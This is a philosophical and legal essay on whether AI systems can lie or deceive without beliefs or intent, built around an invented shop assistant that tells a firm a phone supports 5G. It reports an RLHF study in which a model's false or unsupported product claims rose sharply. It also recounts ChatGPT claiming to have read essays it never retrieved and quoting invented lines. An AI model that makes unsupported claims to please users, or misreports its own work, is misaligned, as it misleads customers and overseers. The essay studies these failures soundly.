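# Deception and manipulation without intent: when the speaker has no belief that what it says is false

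## The question, the cases and the terms

Deception without intent is a disputed category in philosophy, law and research on artificial intelligence. It covers cases in which a speaker leads someone to believe a falsehood without believing that the statement is false. Many philosophers hold that deceiving is by definition intentional, which would make the category empty. The dispute now matters in practice because language models, AI systems that answer questions for shops, banks and hospitals, can state falsehoods persuasively, and nobody has settled whether they believe anything. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a model that invents a slanderous story about a real person. The story may do damage even though no human meant to deceive anyone with it.

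### One sentence and three product records

In an invented case, a small firm asks a shop's AI assistant whether a certain phone supports 5G. The assistant answers that it does, and the firm buys ten for its staff at £200 each. The phone does not support 5G, and without it each one is worth £140, so the firm has lost £600. Nobody at the shop wrote the answer, and nobody there or at the company that built the assistant wanted it to be false.

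The case has three versions, which differ only in the product record available to the assistant when it answers. In version A, the record reads "no 5G". In version B, it is blank on 5G. In version C, it reads "yes", which is wrong. The firm reads the same sentence and loses £600 in every version, so if the versions deserve different verdicts, the reason must be something other than the words or the harm.

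The assistant is a language model. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of human writing, which teaches it facts and ways of arguing as well as grammar. They then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's answers and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A rater usually sees an answer before its consequences. A buyer who is told "Yes, it supports 5G" is pleased at the time and disappointed only when the phones arrive, after the answer has been rated.

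In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment very close to the phone case. They used 1,200 scenarios set in a virtual shop, where the assistant has a table of product features, such as 5G support, and the customer can see only the price. For each scenario they set the feature the customer asked about to present, absent or unspecified, and had another language model classify what the assistant claimed. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases where the table listed it as absent and 20.9% of cases where it was unspecified. After RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, the figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. Versions A and B both occur often in this experiment, but Version C has no counterpart because the researchers treated the table as the truth.

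Llama-3-8b is a small, old model, and its trainers rewarded immediate satisfaction, so the percentages can't be used to predict what a current shop assistant would do. But the results show that a common training method can produce the phone sentence without anyone asking for a false one.

### Five questions about the sentence

The firm's owner might say that the assistant lied, that the shop cheated and that somebody ought to pay, all in one breath. At least five questions are tangled up in that complaint:

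1. Was the statement false or misleading?
2. Was it deceptive or manipulative?
3. Was it wrong?
4. Is anyone culpable, that is, does anyone deserve blame?
5. Is anyone liable, that is, would a court make anyone pay?

A statement about a phone is false if it doesn't match the facts about the phone, and misleading if it tends to give people who hear it false beliefs. A fund manager who talks about strong past returns but leaves out the high risks misleads without saying anything false. We can call a statement false or misleading without knowing what the speaker believes or intends, but calling it "deceptive" usually requires knowing this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), many philosophers use "deceive" only for causing false beliefs on purpose, and use "mislead" for accidental cases too.

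The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion. Its examples include guilt trips, nagging and exaggerating the advantages of a choice. Theorists explain manipulation in terms of faulty reasoning, trickery or pressure, and they disagree about whether it requires intent. An assistant that hurried the firm into ordering before midnight might count as manipulative even if everything it said about the phone were true.

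A manipulative act may still be the right thing to do. The same entry describes a hypothetical interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden, and few people would condemn the interrogator on balance. Small children sometimes behave manipulatively before they can form complicated intentions, and their age may make them less blameworthy without making the behaviour less manipulative.

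Legal liability is a separate question from moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, on the law of private wrongs, recounts the leading case of a farmer who had been warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because he had fallen short of what a reasonable person would have done. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing in 1881, thought such cases showed that judges were deciding who should pay for an injury, not how the defendant would fare in "the courts of heaven".

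Blame and liability also require someone to hold responsible. In the phone case, the candidates include the shop, the assistant's developer and whoever keeps the product records. Whether the assistant itself is a candidate is part of the dispute. Ayres and Balkin (2024) exclude it in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They regard AI programs as technologies that some people use and that affect other people, and they look for responsibility among those people.

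### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers grade fault largely by what a person was thinking, or should have been thinking. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines these levels of fault in terms that are also useful outside criminal law. The definitions are easiest to understand if we imagine a human salesperson in the assistant's place.

A person intends a result when their "conscious object" is to bring it about. Tarsney points out that intent to deceive has two parts. The speaker intends to make someone believe something, and also believes that it is false. A salesperson who has read "no 5G" and wants the firm to think otherwise has both.

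Under the Code, a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A salesperson is reckless, for example, if they notice the blank in the record, realise that the phone may well lack 5G, and say yes anyway. In the law of fraud, the word also describes a speaker who does not care whether the statement is true.

A person is negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would take, even if they don't notice the risk. The salesperson who answers from habit and never opens the record is the obvious candidate for negligence. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) distinguishes recklessness from negligence by whether the person is aware of the risk, and allows that courts may find algorithms incapable of the higher grades of intent. Courts might then judge whether an algorithm was negligent by comparing it with a reasonable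 human or with a "reasonable robot".

### Three meanings of "no beliefs"

The claim that an assistant does not believe its statements are false can mean more than one thing, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

On the most radical reading, the assistant has no beliefs about phones or anything else. Philosophers disagree about this. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann 2026) describes one camp that ascribes beliefs to a model when doing so best explains its behaviour, and another that looks for internal states that represent the truth. Sceptics reply that a model only repeats patterns from its training text, or that any beliefs belong to a character it plays. If the assistant has no beliefs, then its beliefs cannot differ between versions A, B and C, and there is no hidden conviction to find. The remaining question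 is which of the five verdicts can apply without a believing speaker, and which must rest on the people around the machine.

A speaker may also have beliefs about other things but none on the point at issue. People are often in this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying reports an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is in fact dangerous. Version B of the phone case, where the record is blank, looks similar. The dispute here is whether persuading someone of a claim counts as deceiving them if the speaker has no view on it. In practice, the assistant could have answered that it did not know.

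In other cases the speaker has a relevant belief, but the statement takes no account of it. Version A can be read this way. Liang and colleagues tried to detect such cases by putting the factual question to the model separately, in multiple-choice form, and taking the probability it gave to each answer as an estimate of its belief. After RLHF, the model's claims to customers no longer tracked these estimates. The researchers concluded that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. Anyone who accepts the estimates as beliefs must then decide whether having the belief is enough for deceit, or whether the belief must also play some part in producing the statement. Better records would not help with this speaker, because the record in version A was already correct.

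In version C, by contrast, if the assistant has beliefs, it presumably believes that the phone supports 5G and says what it believes. The human equivalent in the encyclopedia entry is Steffi, who wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. She also has no belief that her statement is false, for the ordinary reason that she is mistaken.

However, the versions match the meanings only loosely. Anyone at the shop can look up the record, but the assistant's beliefs have to be inferred. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that the beliefs of language models depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An assistant with "no 5G" in its record might be playing an eager salesperson, in which case it is unclear whether it is ignoring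 its own belief or the character's when it says "yes".

These distinctions determine which answers count as deceptive in a deception evaluation, a test that measures whether, or how often, an AI system deceives under a stated definition. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model "itself considers false", so a tester who adopts that definition needs evidence of the model's beliefs and aims. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, requires only that the system's behaviour induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that suit its objectives, "regardless of mental-state analogues". A tester using this definition can study the effect on listeners without establishing what the model believes. Liang and colleagues counted any positive claim the assistant made as deceptive if the record was negative or blank, so versions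 A and B would both count.

Researchers disagree about whether a count that ignores mental states measures deception. Thormann objects that behavioural definitions do not consistently separate deception from error. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a broad behavioural definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model gave the answer it did.

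### Definitions made for speakers with minds

Earlier writers on deception argued about which belief a deceiver needs, but they seldom had to ask whether the speaker had a mind. Only a person could tell a customer that a phone supports 5G, and a person with no belief about the phone still had many beliefs about other things. Michael, for example, has no view on the state of the bridge, but he knows what a bridge is and intends to convince Gertrude.

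On a widely accepted account by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, from 1977, making a statement also requires beliefs. The speaker must believe that an expression has a standard use in some language and must intend the hearer to recognise that use. A speaker with no beliefs could not make a statement on this account, so the question of whether it had lied would not arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses machines as recipients of what people say, not as speakers. On the traditional definition, one cannot lie to something one takes to be a robot, though one can lie to other people by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine.

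Lawyers made the same assumption. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that the standard of care in negligence refers to a reasonable person, and that most crimes of intent require a guilty mind. Ayres and Balkin warn that where liability depends on intention, a business might escape it by using a program that has none. Courts have some experience with such actors, since a corporation has no single human intention. They sometimes ascribe an intention to the actor and sometimes apply an external standard of conduct, regardless of the actor's actual state of mind.

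For a long time it was also easy to find a person behind the machine. A fraudster who has a language model write phishing emails intends to deceive. The intent is harder to find when a political campaign has a model write a separate message to each voter, since, as Tarsney notes, some of those messages may contain falsehoods that nobody on the staff knows about. The shop with the 5G phone is in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a case without words. An algorithm tries out variations of a website's design and keeps whichever ones sell more, so it may settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them.

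## What lying and deceiving require a speaker to believe and intend

### The traditional definition of lying

Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of lying, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject lists seventeen. The most widely accepted, usually known as the traditional definition, has four conditions:

1. The speaker makes a statement, in words or other conventional signs.
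2. The speaker believes the statement to be false.
3. The speaker addresses it to another person.
4. The speaker intends that person to believe it.

A true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks Gris is somewhere else, but the guards find him in the cemetery. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true. A lie also doesn't have to succeed. A child who knows she has homework but tells her mother she has none has lied, even if her mother doesn't believe her.

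All four conditions for lying therefore depend on the speaker's mind, including the two that don't explicitly mention belief or intention. A speaker who addresses someone must believe that the listener is a person who can understand. On Chisholm and Feehan's account, the speaker must also have beliefs about what the words mean in order to make a statement.

A human salesperson who reads "no 5G" in the record and tells the firm "yes", hoping the firm will believe it, meets all four conditions. If the record is blank and the salesperson has no opinion, the second condition isn't met, so the answer isn't a lie. An assistant with no beliefs can't lie on this definition, whatever the record contains.

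### Lying without hoping to be believed

Several philosophers have since argued that a liar need not intend to deceive anyone. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who cheated in an exam and denies it to the dean. The dean knows the student is guilty, and the student knows this, but the dean only punishes students who confess. In another of Carson's examples, a witness who fears the defendant gives false testimony without expecting the court to believe it. Both seem to be lying, though neither intends to deceive anyone. Defenders of the traditional definition reply either that the student and the witness do intend to deceive or that they are not lying.

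If lying does not require an intention to deceive, something else has to separate lies from jokes and lines in a play, and the critics disagree about what.

| Philosopher | What the speaker believes about the statement | What else makes it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Carson | That it is false or probably false (in an alternative version, the speaker merely does not believe it true) | The speaker guarantees its truth to the listener |
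| Jennifer Saul | That it is false | The speaker thinks the setting is one where statements carry such a guarantee |
| Roy Sorensen | The speaker does not believe it | The speaker asserts it |
| Don Fallis | That it is false | The speaker intends to break the conversational norm against communicating falsehoods |
| Andreas Stokke | That it is false | The speaker proposes that everyone in the conversation accept it |

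Fallis also argues, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), that the traditional definition fails even for lies that are meant to deceive.

Saul, Fallis and Stokke all keep the condition that the speaker believes the statement is false, so their definitions exclude a speaker without beliefs, as the traditional one does. They were interested in speakers who know they are saying something false and don't expect to fool anyone. The phone case is nearly the opposite, because the customer fully believes what is said and the speaker may not know anything.

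Sorensen's definition and Carson's alternative version differ in requiring only that the speaker does not believe the statement. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin similarly holds that people lie when they assert, without qualification, a claim they are agnostic about. The salesperson with the blank record would then be a liar too.

### Believing it false and not believing it true

A person can believe a statement, disbelieve it, or do neither. "Believes it false" covers only disbelief, while "does not believe it true" also covers having no view. If B stands for "the speaker believes that" and *p* for the statement, the two conditions are B(not-*p*) and not-B(*p*). Only something that has beliefs can satisfy the first, but even something without beliefs, such as a stone, satisfies the second.

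Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe", which has an odd result for a speaker without beliefs. If the shop's assistant can assert things but has no beliefs, it would be lying when it ignored the record in version A, filled the blank in version B, and repeated the record in version C. It would be lying even when it correctly told a customer that some other phone supports 5G. Carson's definition also requires the statement to be false, so on his alternative version only the false answers could be lies. But that version still wouldn't distinguish an invented answer from one copied from a faulty record. Lacking a belief is a useful test for people because they usually have beliefs about what they tell others.

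The distinction also affects how far a listener can trust a speaker. In *Liar!*, Webber (2013) separates two assumptions we might make about a speaker, that they assert only what they believe true and that they never assert what they believe false. Someone who talks without any view on the matter violates only the first. Webber concludes that lying damages a speaker's credibility more, because after a lie we can no longer make either assumption. A speaker that has no beliefs, however, never says what it believes false, but this gives a listener no reason to trust what it says.

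Webber suggests challenging a suspected bluffer by asking whether they actually believe what they said. A bluffer who doesn't want to become a liar has a reason to back down. This probably doesn't work on a language model. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She became suspicious and asked whether it was really reading them. ChatGPT, which had not retrieved the essays, answered that it was reading "every word" and cited lines that she had never written.

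### Michael, Gertrude and the bridge

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving doesn't require a statement. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase to make the thief think the house will be empty. Deceiving also differs from lying in that it requires success, since nobody has been deceived until they hold a false belief.

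Bas van Fraassen's example of the bridge is a problem for the traditional definition. Michael had no view on whether the bridge was safe, but he intentionally got Gertrude to believe that it was, when in fact it was dangerous. Because he doesn't believe that what he told her is false, the traditional definition implies that he hasn't deceived her about the bridge. He does count as a deceiver on Carson's broader definition, on which a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe something false that the deceiver *does not believe to be true*.

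If Michael sincerely thought the bridge was safe, he would not be deceiving Gertrude on either definition. If he thought it was unsafe but it turned out to be safe, he would also not be deceiving her about the bridge, although he would have behaved just as badly as if it had been unsafe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this kind of case does not necessarily defeat the traditional definition. One possible defence is that Michael has deceived Gertrude about himself. He knows that he has no idea about the bridge, and by sounding sure he makes her think that he does. He knows that this belief is false, so the traditional definition covers it. Chisholm and Feehan similarly say that the falsehood a liar tries to get across is normally "I believe what I am telling you".

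This defence works less well for an example from Annette Barnes. Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives, so that Evelyn is sure to think she has seen a rabbit. Evelyn phones to say she is looking at one, and it is the fake. Alyce can't tell which rabbit Evelyn is looking at, so she doesn't believe Evelyn is wrong, and she hasn't pretended to know anything. Yet it is natural to say her trick worked, which counts in favour of Carson's definition.

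If a speaker with no beliefs at all took Michael's place, it couldn't be hiding its own ignorance, because it would have no beliefs about what it knows. It would automatically satisfy Carson's belief condition, also because it has no beliefs. Gertrude would still have a false belief, so whether the speaker deceived her would depend entirely on the word "intentionally".

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, notes that most scholars think doing something intentionally requires some kind of desire to do it and some knowledge or belief that one is doing it. If they are right, a speaker without beliefs has no intentions either, and Carson's definition excludes it after all. The definition still includes Michael, because he has beliefs about what will convince Gertrude. So a model with no view on 5G could deceive the firm in Carson's sense, but only if it has beliefs about other things.

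Perhaps a weaker kind of intention is enough, such as something like a goal of leaving customers convinced, which training could give an assistant. But then the assistant would deceive someone whenever it pursued this goal and convinced them of a falsehood. The table applies this reasoning to the phone. It assumes that the human salesperson believes whatever is in the record, has no opinion if the record is blank, and wants the firm to believe the answer.

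| Definition | Salesperson, record says no (A) | Salesperson, record blank (B) | Salesperson, record wrongly says yes (C) | Speaker with no beliefs, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition of lying | Lie | No lie | No lie | No lie |
| Sorensen's definition of lying | Lie | Lie | No lie | Lie, if it can assert |
| Traditional definition of deceiving | Deceives | Does not deceive | Does not deceive | Does not deceive |
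| Carson's broader definition of deceiving | Deceives | Deceives | Does not deceive | Deceives, if it can intend the firm to believe the answer |

Version C shows a problem with the weaker belief condition. When a salesperson trusts a faulty record, we call the mistake honest because the salesperson believed the answer. A speaker without beliefs can't make an honest mistake in this sense. If we relax the definition of intention enough to say that such a speaker deceives, we can't excuse a wrong answer from a faulty record in the usual way, by saying that the speaker believed the answer.

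### Deceiving by accident

Some philosophers avoid the problem by dropping intention from the definition of deceiving. Demos, Chisholm and Feehan, Adler and Gert hold that a person can deceive someone inadvertently or by mistake. For example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books. On this view Steffi has deceived Paul, although what she said was true and she did not mean to mislead him. Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition also includes allowing someone to keep a false belief, whether or not one meant to.

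On a definition like this, the phone assistant deceives the firm in all three versions, whatever it believes. The usual reply, from Carson, Saul and others, is that Steffi has only *misled* Paul. If causing a false belief is enough for deceiving, the word covers far too much. A white wall that looked red under a red light would deceive anyone who therefore believed it was red.

People do say that appearances are deceptive, so the broad usage isn't a mistake. The two sides agree about what happened between Steffi and Paul, so their dispute is partly about a word. But "deceive" is usually an accusation, and people don't accuse inanimate objects. Someone who uses the broad sense to conclude that the assistant deceived the firm in version C can't then blame the assistant simply because deceiving is wrong. People think of deceiving as wrong mostly because of the intentional cases.

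### Whether a machine can assert anything

Lying, unlike deceiving, requires a statement. Most of Carson's fellow critics think that statement must be an assertion, and it isn't obvious that a language model can make assertions.

Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false even if the chatbot has no mind, because sentences get their meanings from social conventions. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning and is true when a chatbot produces it. Complaints about chatbots also depend on their words having meaning, since it makes no sense to object that a model invented a quotation unless its words refer to something. Philosophers in the tradition of Paul Grice hold instead that meaningful speech depends on the speaker's intention to communicate. If models have no such intentions, it seems to follow that their output isn't really language and can't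 be true or false. On Stone and Stojnić's view, the assistant's sentence about the phone is false, which is enough to call it misleading. They leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything by what it produces.

Asserting takes more than producing a meaningful sentence. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone hasn't asserted it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to think that chatbots do assert. First, one function of their output seems to be to inform. Second, they also seem to use words in different ways, such as asking questions, telling stories and giving warnings, and we object to falsehoods in some of these but not in others. Third, they defend what they have said when challenged and withdraw it when corrected, much as people do.

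The same paper sets out four objections to this: chatbots don't understand their words, they lack beliefs and intentions, they can't keep track of what their listeners think, and the norms of assertion don't apply to them. The objection about beliefs bears directly on Sorensen's definition. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that our concept of assertion is tied to deciding whether to say what one believes. If he was right, a speaker with no beliefs never asserts anything, so we avoid the odd result that it lies every time it speaks.

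Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, rely on norms instead. They argue that a speaker can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it for errors. Models trained to give correct answers may meet the first condition, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, losing credibility counts as a sanction only if it is bad *for the speaker*. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to our opinion of it, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, and few people would say that it makes assertions.

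The shop does have something to lose, so perhaps the assistant asserts things on the shop's behalf. The philosopher Philip Nickel illustrates this idea with a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request is his even though she does the talking. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position. The objection is weaker when a shop puts an assistant on its own website to answer customers.

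But even if the shop made the assertion, it doesn't follow that anyone lied. In version A, an employee may have known that the phone lacked 5G, but the assistant made the statement, and no employee knew what it would tell the firm. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a related problem, arguing that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody responsible for some of their speech. It concludes that we must either deny that these machines speak or widen our idea of responsibility.

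Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who is asked what she did today and says "zoo!" is doing something close to asserting, though she may not understand the norms of assertion or think about what her listener knows. They think chatbots are similar, but with a different mix of abilities. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, also treats assertion as a matter of degree, because a chatbot's output fits some accounts of assertion better than others. A graded answer seems more plausible than a flat yes or no, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant can lie, because the definitions of lying were written for speakers who clearly assert and none of them covers a speaker that only partly asserts.

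### Whether people say that a robot lied

In a 1981 experiment, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave people eight versions of a story, varying whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. Whether people called the statement a lie depended most on whether the speaker believed it was false and least on whether it was actually false.

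Kneer tested whether people apply the same idea to a robot. He recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform and analysed the answers of 333. Each read one version of a story about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel. Ken is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. In half the versions she is in her office, and in the other half she has gone out without Ken knowing, so his statement is accidentally true.

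When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. In every version, roughly three quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. Participants were less willing to say this of the robot than of the human when the statement was true, but not when it was false. On a scale from 1 to 7, they blamed the robot about as much as the human.

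These results are evidence against the idea that people simply refuse to call a machine a liar. They don't show that people would call a machine without beliefs a liar, because in the story Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office, so the robot meets the traditional belief condition by stipulation. The story corresponds to a version A of the phone case in which we already know that the assistant believes its record.

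When Ken's statement was false, about 10 percentage points more participants said that he lied than said that he intended to deceive, which hints at a looser concept of lying. Kneer reports a reviewer's suggestion that some of them may have seen the statement as an indifferent lie, told without caring whether the guest believed it. Even so, these participants had read that Ken thought his statement was false.

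Kneer called for replications with other stories and methods, but the closest later studies addressed different questions. Andres Rosero and colleagues used written scenarios to study how people perceive deceptive behaviour by social robots, as reported in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024). Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied people's experience of deceptive information from ChatGPT. They found that whom people hold responsible varies with their education and with how often they think such information occurs. An experimenter could test the belief condition itself by keeping Kneer's hotel scenario but giving the robot no information about where the manager is.

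## Bullshit and indifference to truth

Suppose a hotel receptionist has no idea where the manager is and tells a guest that she is out. He hasn't lied by the traditional definition, but he hasn't been honest either. Philosophers often call this bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Many writers have applied the term to language models, partly because a bullshitter doesn't have to believe that the statement is false. They disagree about what else a bullshitter needs to have in mind.

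### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt's essay *On bullshit* (1986) borrows an anecdote from Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein. After having her tonsils out, she told Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. He was disgusted and told her that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt thinks this was absurdly intolerant, but he takes Wittgenstein's complaint to be that Pascal described her feelings without even trying to get the description right. Frankfurt regards this "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit. Pascal wasn't lying, because she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a careless mistake either.

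A liar and a bullshitter both pretend to be trying to tell the truth, but the liar hides that he wants us to believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter hides that he doesn't much care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers because he wants to look patriotic. The orator isn't trying to change anyone's beliefs about American history, and what he says may even be true, just as a salesperson who says "yes" to every question about every phone will often be right. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy and is objectionable because of how it was made.

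Frankfurt calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". A liar defies the truth but still pays attention to it, because he has to think he knows it and fit his falsehood to the facts around it, whereas a bullshitter ignores it. Frankfurt also thinks that people who say whatever suits them may lose the habit of attending to how things are. But we can't infer from his ranking whether lies or bullshit harm listeners more, since the firm loses £600 on its phones whether a liar or a bullshitter sold them.

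Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't understand. A shop assistant that is supposed to answer any question about any product is in that position whenever the record is blank, as in version B of the phone case.

Frankfurt's essay leaves some doubt about what is essential to bullshit. Pascal shows a lack of concern for accuracy, but it's hard to believe she was hiding anything. Yet Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is up to. *The Wrong of Bullshit* (Harris, 2023) explains that Frankfurt's later book, *On Truth*, includes both conditions and adds that the speaker hides the indifference in order to manipulate people. Frankfurt also confines bullshit to settings where listeners reasonably expect the truth, so a novelist isn't bullshitting. Most human bullshitters probably meet all these conditions.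 A speaker without a mind might lack concern for accuracy, but it couldn't try to hide anything.

### Rival accounts

*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) lists several competing definitions of bullshitting. Some philosophers define it as speaking without adequate evidence, others as indifference toward inquiry, and others as speaking with insufficient concern for the audience. A person can meet one definition without meeting another. For example, a salesperson might believe that all new phones support 5G but never have checked. He isn't a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, because he cares about the truth and thinks he is telling it, but he may well be speaking without adequate evidence. If he would have checked for a friend but didn't bother for the firm, he also shows too little concern for his audience.

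The definition based on evidence is the easiest to apply to a machine, because we can ask what information an answer was based on without asking what the machine believes or cares about.

Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis proposed that bullshitting involves indifference toward inquiry, which they think of as the shared project of exchanging true information. A liar who wants you to accept a particular false answer is still taking part in that project, though he is trying to misdirect it. The patriotic orator isn't interested in answering any question about history.

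On this account, most liars are not bullshitters. Frankfurt first treated lying and bullshitting as separate, but later accepted that they can overlap. He thought that advertisers decide what to say without caring what is true, and that if they know what they say is false, they are also lying.

In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) use two examples to reconsider their earlier view. Jerry doesn't want to go to Ben's house for dinner, so he says he is having dinner with his mother. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella for his trip to Chicago, so she tells him it always rains there at that time of year. Both say something they believe is false and hope to be believed. But some people feel that Louise, unlike Jerry, is also bullshitting.

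To explain the difference, Stokke and Fallis suggest asking whether the truth guides what a speaker says. Let *p* be the statement. The truth does not guide the speaker if both of these are so:

- if the speaker believed *p*, they would say *p* for certain reasons;
- if the speaker believed *p* was false, they would say *p* for the same reasons.

Louise would say that it always rains in Chicago to sell the umbrella, whether or not she believed it. If Jerry really were having dinner with his mother, he would say so because it was true. Stokke and Fallis admit that someone could describe Louise like Jerry, as a person who would have told the truth if it had been convenient. The test therefore depends on knowing people's reasons, which is harder in a real shop than in an invented story.

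A speaker can also be bullshitting under this test when he believes what he says. Suppose the record wrongly shows "yes", as in version C, and a salesperson reads and believes it. If he would have said "yes" anyway to earn his commission, he is bullshitting, even though he is not lying or deceiving under the definitions of those terms.

### Bullshit as negligence

Harris moves further from Frankfurt by arguing that people can bullshit without meaning to, and that bullshit is wrong only when it is negligent.

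Harris argues that bullshit can be justified. A father who has no idea whether there is an afterlife might tell his grieving daughter that her dog has gone to one. He doesn't care at that moment whether it's true, and he hides this from her, so he meets Frankfurt's conditions. Harris thinks he may even deserve praise. An undercover agent who has to improvise as an expert in an unfamiliar field might also be justified. If it can be right to lie in such situations, it can be right to bullshit, even if bullshitting is generally worse.

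Harris also argues that Frankfurt's account has the strange consequence that the worst offenders would stop being bullshitters. Frankfurt thinks that habitual bullshitters can lose the ability to keep track of reality. But then they might no longer know that they are indifferent to the truth, and they can't hide an indifference they don't know about. Harris compares exempting them to excusing drunk drivers because they have been drinking heavily for years.

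Harris drops the requirement that the indifference be deliberate. At a funeral, a woman might politely offer condolences for an uncle she despised without thinking about whether she is sorry. Someone in a job interview might be too exhausted to keep caring about accuracy. Harris counts both as bullshit, and points out that Frankfurt's own example of Pascal involves no strategy either.

Harris uses the law of negligence to explain when bullshit is wrong. A roofer who throws building material into a busy street without looking may be lazy, ignorant or malicious, but she is negligent because a reasonable person would have looked. A speaker can be negligent about the truth in the same way. In Harris's example, someone at an office meal asks you whether a dish contains peanut oil. You take the question for small talk, it doesn't occur to you that anyone might be allergic, and you say "no" without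 having any idea. The person who asked ends up in hospital. Harris thinks you are clearly culpable.

This is very close to version B of the phone case. It also shows that we can answer two of the five questions about the phone separately. You didn't set out to deceive anyone about the oil, and Harris accepts that bullshit need not involve deception. But you are to blame for what happened.

Frankfurt might object that this confuses bullshit with carelessness, since he denied that Pascal's fault was a lapse of attention. But Harris doesn't treat all careless speech as bullshit. A salesperson who looks up the phone and reads the wrong line of the table may be negligent, but he isn't indifferent to the truth, because he is trying to get the answer right.

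Harris adds that people who have given others "at least tacit assurance" that they care about accuracy, such as teachers and experts, have a special obligation to avoid bullshit, including the unintentional kind. A shop that invites customers to ask an assistant questions arguably gives them the same assurance.

Listeners have duties too. Harris argues that most bullshit comes from gullible people who repeat what they have heard, but the paper has no data on how much they spread. As a remedy, Harris recommends the early Buddhist view that another person's word is never enough for knowledge, so we should accept it provisionally at most and then test it ourselves. A buyer who followed this advice would have checked the manufacturer's specifications before spending £2,000 on ten phones. But the buyer's failure to check wouldn't excuse a salesperson who made up the answer.

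Chris Heffer had already treated bullshit as a kind of negligence in *All Bullshit and Lies?* (2020). According to Harris, Heffer thinks a speaker's duties of care come from particular roles. Heffer also describes "dogmatic bullshit", in which someone makes a worthless claim because they refuse to revise their beliefs in light of the evidence. Dogmatists may care passionately about the truth, so their fault is disregarding evidence. We might call that reckless, but it would meet the *Model Penal Code*'s definition only if they were aware that they might well be wrong.

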